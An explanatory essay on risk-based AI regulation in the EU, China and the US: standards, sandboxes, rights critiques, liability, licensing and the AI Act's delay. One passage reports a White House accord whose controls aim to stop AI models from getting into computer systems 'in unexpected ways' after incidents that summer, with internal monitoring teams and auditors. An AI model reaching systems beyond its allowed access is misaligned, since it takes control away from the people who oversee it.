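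The maker of CV-ranking software might spend six months ranking real applications for two volunteer employers, whose recruiters choose candidates without seeing the rankings. If the software ranked people with career breaks too low, the company could fix the problem before selling the software, and the authority would know what to look for in rival products.

Each member state must have a sandbox by 2 August 2027, four months before the high-risk duties begin for listed uses such as hiring. A company that joined a sandbox on that date couldn't finish a six-month trial before those duties begin. Some countries may open theirs earlier, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Lithuania has already launched pilots.

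TC260 also recommends sandboxes in version 3.0 of its framework, so that developers of new technology can make mistakes and correct them. Officials who have spent months helping a company may be reluctant to punish it later. An authority can reduce this risk by having different staff inspect the finished product.

### Turning legal phrases into tests

An inspector can't check whether software has the "appropriate" level of accuracy that Article 15 requires until somebody decides what "appropriate" means. In the EU, that decision falls mainly to two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. The Commission asks them for a standard, experts from the member countries draft it, and the national standards bodies comment and vote. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and systems that meet the standard are then presumed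 to comply with the requirements it covers.

A standard for hiring software might require the provider to measure how often the software rejects qualified applicants, separately for women and men, on a set number of cases. Without such a standard, one provider could report overall accuracy and another the error rate for each group, and both could call their method appropriate. Late standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties, so the committees that write them, which sit outside the legislature, in effect helped decide when the law would apply.

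Standards for general-purpose models have progressed even less. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. It refers developers to the code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't bring the presumption of compliance.

### Does industry write its own rules?

Companies help write the rules in both places. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of version 2.0 of the Chinese framework, alongside laboratories, universities and technical organisations close to the government. Companies also helped TC260 draft version 3.0.

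Critics say that companies dominate standard-setting and so decide how strictly the law will bind them. Committee work takes years of meetings, and a large developer can spare an engineer for them far more easily than a consumer group or a small firm can. This imbalance can affect standards even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, engineers from companies that sell hiring software may prefer to measure overall accuracy because they have always done so and their products do well on it. If nobody speaks for rejected applicants, the committee may never discuss error rates for each demographic group.

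One argument for involving developers is that regulators lack the expertise to do without them. Sheehan and Singer describe the science of measuring AI safety as immature in China and elsewhere, and many of the people who understand it best work for developers. An official who has never trained a model might require a test that every product passes or that no product can pass. China develops standards with leading technologists so that it can revise them often and avoid heavier regulation.

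This reply justifies giving companies a large role in deciding how to measure errors, but not letting them decide how many errors the public must accept. That is a political question, and engineers are no better placed to answer it than anyone else. A committee could propose the test and leave the pass mark to a public authority, with published drafts and funding for groups that can't afford to attend. The Commission can already refuse a weak standard, and write a substitute when suitable standards are missing, but it needs expert staff to recognise a weak one.

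The EU gives commercial and non-commercial groups a formal but purely advisory role through the AI Act's Advisory Forum. In November 2026 its members elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and one from Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, to represent commercial views. In China, the Cyberspace Administration's guidance limits what companies can gain for themselves. TC260 also calls for oversight by society, but Sheehan and Singer mention no consumer or civil liberties group among the contributors to version 2.0.

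### Reports from outsiders

A regulator with a few dozen staff relies on other people to report problems. According to 高, the Commission has opened three channels for this. Members of the public can complain about breaches of the rules that the AI Office supervises. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain if the model's developer breaches its duties, for example by withholding documentation. People who work with a model provider can report wrongdoing confidentially.

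Each group has different information. A start-up would notice that a model's documentation omits its poor results in Finnish, while a member of the public would see only bad answers. An engineer inside the developer may know that managers cancelled a safety test, which neither of the others could discover. The confidential channel is therefore particularly useful for risks that arise before release, provided that staff trust that using it won't harm their careers.

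### The United States in 2026

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

The government soon used compulsion as well. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these interventions amount to a licensing system in practice.

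The withdrawal shows that export controls can take a model off the market within days, whereas the Commission was still assessing replies about the summer incidents in December. But export controls were not designed as a set of risk tiers for AI. Developers covered by the AI Act can read what counts as systemic risk and what they must do about it. American developers have much less guidance if officials can withdraw a model without first publishing how dangerous it must be to justify withdrawal.

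The third arrangement is a September 2026 accord between the White House and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord's four commitments centre on independent audits and internal controls, and at first had no dates.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists some measures the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's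 *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", an aim that fits the incidents of that summer.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but it is a good question. In the EU, a public authority has to approve and monitor a notified body before its certificates count. The accord also sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on 31 December and still have no completed audit a year later without breaking the rules.

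## Is risk the right basis for AI rules?

No regulator can examine every AI product on sale, so lawmakers have to choose where officials look first and which companies carry the heaviest duties. The argument for choosing by risk has three premises:

1. Some uses of AI can do far more harm than others.
2. Regulators have the time and staff to check only a few of them.
3. Uniform rules would either burden harmless uses or leave dangerous ones too free.

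To illustrate the third, suppose every AI product needed the quality system that high-risk providers must have, which can cost more than €190,000 to set up. The maker of a free crossword app would probably give up. If every product instead faced only rules light enough for that app, a hospital could buy a triage model that nobody had tested.

Anyone who accepts these premises has good reason to want stricter rules for riskier systems. But the premises don't establish who should judge the risk or what to do when nobody can judge it, and most of the criticism concerns those two questions.

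### Are the EU's tiers really based on risk?

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts risk-based regulation but argues that the AI Act departs from it. Ebers is a law professor at the University of Tartu. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported the research, which is a reason to read the paper carefully but doesn't make its arguments wrong.

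Some critics object that the EU fixed its categories in advance instead of looking at each system. A program that finds duplicate records can fall under a listed use, and its provider then has to justify an exemption. Health software that doesn't legally count as a medical device can fall outside the high-risk duties even if it could harm patients. An app for identifying edible wild mushrooms isn't on the list either, although a mistake could kill someone.

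Ebers also finds little evidence behind the categories. The European Commission relied heavily on public consultations and admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. By Ebers's account, the computing threshold for general-purpose models was partly a political bargain, because France and Germany lobbied to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

The third complaint is that the Act gives too little weight to benefits. Suppose one cancer-detection program misses two tumours in a hundred but nobody can explain how it works, while another that doctors can follow step by step misses six. It is unclear whether the Act would let a provider justify the first program's opacity on the grounds that it finds four more tumours in every hundred.

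Ebers thinks the Commission could repair much of this without a new statute:

- remove or change listed uses on the basis of evidence, and explain the method
- treat benefits as a separate criterion to weigh against risk, instead of one factor among many
- revise the computing threshold and add other measures of what a model can do
- issue guidelines that ask less of predictable, rule-based software than of machine learning
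- explain how the Act fits with overlapping laws, such as those on medical devices

Conflicts between the laws themselves would still need legislation.

Business groups made similar complaints while the Act was still a draft. Gerlach, in *The case of the EU AI Act*, called for case-by-case assessment and cited a survey in which a third to a half of start-ups thought their technology might count as high-risk. The Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent. The survey recorded companies' fears about the draft, so it can't show how many the final law covers.

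Gasiola and colleagues reply that the Act does weigh benefits, but that the legislators did most of the weighing themselves. The legislators allowed some otherwise banned uses when the purpose was good enough, and left minimal-risk systems alone because the burden of regulating them would outweigh the benefit. This supports the Act's overall design, but is less help to the maker of the cancer program, who still doesn't know whether the program's accuracy can make up for how hard it is to understand.

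Case-by-case assessment also falls to either companies with money at stake or regulators with no staff to spare, a problem its supporters tend to overlook. A fixed list contains mistakes, but they are public and companies can plan around them. Ebers's proposal to update the list using evidence seems better than abandoning it.

### Rights that hold at any level of risk

On fundamental rights, Ebers agrees with critics from the opposite side of the debate. An activity either violates a right or it doesn't, whereas risk is a matter of degree. Risk analysis also tends to look at the average person, so a good overall result can hide grave harm to a few people. The EU chose a risk-based approach partly because it has no general power to harmonise human rights law, and it based the Act instead on its power to remove barriers to trade.

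Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021), in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, opposed the risk-based approach before the Commission had published its draft. Writing for the digital rights group Access Now, they argued that companies would weigh their own operational risks against other people's rights and would have an interest in playing down the danger. They also objected to the word "risk" because it implies that safeguards can always reduce the danger to a tolerable level. In their view, no safeguard could make remote biometric identification or software that guesses people's gender from their faces compatible with human rights.

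Their model was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, a customer can ask a bookshop what personal data it holds about her, just as a patient can ask a hospital, even if the bookshop could do little harm. Risk affects how much a company must do to protect the data, but people keep their rights at every level of risk. Under the AI Act, people have a right to an explanation only if the system is high-risk.

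Data protection law and the AI Act also differ in when an authority can step in. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that data protection law lets a supervisory authority halt a risky plan before it is carried out. Under the AI Act, a council that assesses its hiring software has to send in the results but can start using the software without waiting for an answer.

Access Now wanted anyone who develops or uses AI, in any field, to show through a human rights impact assessment that their system doesn't violate rights. With 61 other organisations, it also called for bans on the most dangerous uses. The Act includes bans, though several have exceptions, and it requires rights assessments mainly from public bodies. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi conclude that moving away from the GDPR's approach makes the Act less able to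 protect human rights.

The best reply is that the AI Act adds duties without taking away rights under the GDPR, which still applies whenever an AI system processes personal data. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, go further and dispute the contrast between rights-based and risk-based regulation. They argue that rights in both laws work largely as tools for managing risk.

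Access Now also overstates EU law when it claims that human rights can't be balanced against companies' interests. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the freedom to conduct a business, and courts weigh that freedom against privacy. Officials also lack the staff to review an assessment for every use of AI. If a million businesses each filed one, officials would read almost none.

A narrower version of the rights argument still holds despite these replies. The law can use risk to decide how much checking a company must do and still give everyone the same basic rights. Letting people ask why a program rejected them takes little work for a regulator, so there is a good case for extending the right to an explanation beyond the high-risk tier.

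### The cliff edge and the small harms

Duties increase sharply at any threshold, as they do for the provider of the CV converter once the tool scores applicants. Companies therefore have a strong reason to stay just below the threshold. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that they learn to design systems to avoid the stricter categories, for example by splitting a product into parts or renaming it, without making it much safer.

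A company could sell one program that puts CVs into a common layout and another that extracts each applicant's years of experience. An employer could then sort those numbers in an ordinary spreadsheet, which isn't AI. Each program might count as preparatory, even though the employer gets a ranked list of applicants. The same paper describes the opposite problem, in which a model that is low-risk alone becomes dangerous as part of a larger process.

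Small harms that affect many people also count for little in the tiers. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where each post may harm a user's mental health only slightly. A company that assesses the risk per post will find a tiny chance of harm, but over a year of posts the harm can become serious. Similarly, an online shop's pricing software might overcharge four million customers by €3 each. Together they would lose €12 million, but hardly any of them would complain about €3, and retail pricing isn't a listed high-risk use. By contrast, the furniture maker whose hiring tool wrongly ranks one applicant near the bottom every three years has to follow all the duties for high-risk deployers.

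*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes setting the scope of regulation along several dimensions instead of a single threshold. Regulators would consider how severe the outcome could be, whether people can avoid the system and whether it affects vulnerable groups most. A simple formula that helps allocate organs for transplant would then deserve close scrutiny, although it needs almost no computing power. However, companies would find it harder to predict which rules apply. China's five levels make the step from one level to the next smaller, but they also create four boundaries that can be disputed.

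Other laws fill some of the gap. EU consumer law requires traders to tell customers when software has personalised a price, and the Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms assess their effects on users' mental well-being. This fits the advice in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) to identify the precise harm and who is best placed to prevent it. For the overcharged customers, that is the shop, which a consumer authority is probably better suited to deal with than an AI regulator.

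No law can remove the jump entirely, but lawmakers can make it less tempting to hide just below the line. A public register that included companies' reasons for claiming an exemption would have helped, but the EU removed the summary of those reasons from its register in 2026.

### When nobody can estimate the danger

Grading a hazard requires at least a rough idea of how likely it is to cause harm. Fry, drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty instead of risk, because nobody can calculate how likely or how bad the outcome would be.

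Suppose a model might help someone start a pandemic that kills ten million people, and specialists put the yearly probability anywhere between one in a million and one in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives an expected toll of between 10 and 10,000 deaths a year. An assessor could defend almost any grade, because the lower figure would make the model a minor hazard, while the higher one is about half the number of people who die on the EU's roads each year.

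Looking at severity first, as Gasiola and colleagues suggest, tells a regulator which models to worry about, but not whether to allow them.

Kaminski (2023) argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that risk regulation is biased towards adopting technology. Regulators typically try to fix a technology's faults on the assumption that people will use it, so they seldom ask whether people would be better off without it. The method can also make a political choice look technical. The main alternative is precaution, which means restricting something dangerous before there is proof of harm. Vargas and De Gregorio find that EU digital law has been moving away from this principle, and from its traditional focus on scientific evidence, towards the protection of rights and democracy.

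*Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) makes the case for regulating AI as a technology, not only in its particular applications. Ebers resists this, arguing that the duties on models with systemic risk aren't truly risk-based because nobody can specify or quantify such a risk. Ebers may be right about the definition, but that is a poor reason to drop the duties. If the danger could be enormous and nobody can measure it, lawmakers need something other than risk-based rules.

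Licensing is one candidate. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defends a system modelled on American aviation, where the regulator approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its production. An AI developer would have to argue that its model would be safe to release before starting to develop it. This would shift the burden of uncertainty onto the developer. If it couldn't show that its model was safe, it would have to wait, whereas under the AI Act a developer notifies the Commission that its model has crossed the computing threshold and may carry on unless the Commission intervenes.

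Critics of precaution point out that waiting can do harm too. Gerlach argues that any assessment must count the risk of not going ahead, and Ebers notes that the European Parliament called the underuse of AI a "major threat". For example, if a triage model would make fewer dangerous errors than tired nurses do, delaying its use harms patients.

Licensing also depends on tests. Aviation inspectors can draw on decades of crash investigations, but AI evaluators sometimes can't tell which capability level a model has reached. Faced with that uncertainty, an official might refuse every applicant or approve whoever submits the most documentation, which would favour large companies. An outright limit, such as a cap on how well a model may predict text, doesn't require estimating the probability of disaster, but developers already disagree about whether that measure captures what makes a model dangerous.

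The choice should, it seems, depend on whether people can undo the harm. An employer that discovers its hiring tool is unfair can fix it and invite the rejected applicants to apply again, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has been released. For the few models that might make such a disaster possible, a company's failure to show that its model is safe is a good reason to stop, even if some of those models would have turned out harmless.

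### Making companies pay

Lawmakers could also rely more on the courts. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* treats the risk as what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders. Companies create too much risk when other people bear the cost.

Suppose a developer can earn €10 million by releasing a model a month early, with a 1 per cent chance of causing €2 billion in damage. The expected damage is €20 million, so an early release is bad for society but profitable for a company that won't have to pay for the damage. Full liability would make the company wait if it could pay. But a company that owns only €100 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is €1 million and it releases the model anyway. The proposal therefore includes compulsory insurance. The insurer would have to cover the damage and would charge reckless developers more,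 if it could identify them.

Ketan Ramakrishnan observes that rules made in advance are so weak in the United States that general injury law largely governs the most advanced models. He offers a qualified defence of negligence, the rule that makes people pay for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* finds the current law too forgiving, because a victim must prove that some well-established precaution would have prevented the harm. Few precautions are well established in a field this new. Stricter liability would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful.

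Lawsuits work badly for many AI harms. According to Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, these harms tend to be systemic and large in scale, their causes are hard to prove, and some haven't happened yet. A rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked her, let alone be able to show that a fairer program would have got her the job. If a catastrophe is large enough, the company responsible may no longer exist to be sued.

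Liability therefore works better alongside risk regulation than in place of it. Kaminski notes that risk regulation usually does not compensate people who have been hurt. An EU fine for unfair hiring software, for example, would go to the public purse, not to the applicants. Rules made in advance can also make lawsuits easier to win, since the logs and test results that the AI Act requires are the kind of evidence an injured person needs. Kaminski counts liability among the tools that lawmakers have neglected, along with conditional licences and rules on how companies must design their products.

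### Relief, lost protection or borrowed time?

The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties pleased few people. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry called the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

Supporters of the delay are right that companies would have had to meet requirements whose technical standards hardly existed, and that the smallest would have had the most trouble working out what to do. But Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, thinks the debate blames the standards too much. They are voluntary, so the law could have applied without them. It couldn't work without national authorities to enforce it, and many governments were late in setting these up, which is a large part of why companies received extra time.

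The promised savings are hard to quantify. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives a figure of €5 billion by 2029 for the Commission's whole package of digital reforms, which also covers privacy and cookie rules. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has spoken of about €17 billion a year, but that figure covers twelve reform proposals, according to *The EU’s Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore* (Scott, 2026). Neither figure separates out the savings from delaying the AI Act or measures the delay's results.

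The protection lost to the delay is no easier to calculate. At 10,000 a year, the imaginary recruitment platform's software would wrongly rank about 13,000 qualified applicants too low over the sixteen months. The duties would have prevented only some of those errors, and perhaps few in a country with no inspectors. But private employers can keep using software bought before the new date until its design changes significantly, so some of the loss will continue after the delay ends.

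Vera Lúcia Raposo disagrees with both sides, arguing in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act's main faults lie in its design, so moving the dates only gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain". The standards are meant to cover fields as different as health care and policing, but a standard that suits health care may be almost meaningless in policing. Few notified bodies are qualified to check a product under several laws at once. Companies that join regulatory sandboxes must accept close scrutiny but get little in return beyond guidance and protection from fines. Raposo also doubts that complicated rules protect anyone's rights, since they favour those who can afford the most lawyers.

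Much of this is persuasive, but Raposo understates what changed when she says that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". The amendment lets smaller firms simplify their quality systems, requires original providers to help customers who become providers, and allows one notified body to check a product under both the AI Act and its own safety law. The last change addresses the overlap that Ebers complained about, if enough qualified bodies exist. Raposo herself praises the new ban on sexual deepfakes as a specific answer to a specific problem. But few of the changes deal with the risk tiers, and The Good Lobby (2026) suspects that the amendment has made the rules even more complicated.

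The delay will be worthwhile only if the standards are finished and the authorities staffed by December 2027. Companies will then have avoided a good deal of wasted effort. Otherwise, the EU will have given up sixteen months of protection for nothing and will face the same request for more time.

### What has anyone measured?

The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so there is no evidence that they have prevented harm. There is also no good estimate of how much harm the bans or the duties for general-purpose models have prevented since 2025. The Commission admitted that data on AI harms were scarce, so researchers have little baseline to compare later figures with.

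Evidence on investment is no better. Start-ups' fears about a draft and officials' forecasts of savings don't show whether the Act has driven investment away or, as its supporters hope, attracted customers who trust regulated products. Simply comparing investment in Europe and the United States wouldn't settle this, because the two already differed in many ways before the Act.

There are only scattered facts about compliance. For example, some model providers still hadn't published their training summaries in September 2026. This shows that companies don't always follow the rules, but not whether anyone is safer when they do.

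Researchers could use the delay to measure error rates in hiring and credit software now, then again after December 2027, and compare new products with older ones that remain exempt. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies that kept an old product to avoid the rules might differ from the rest. It would still be much better than the existing evidence, provided that someone starts collecting the figures before the duties begin.
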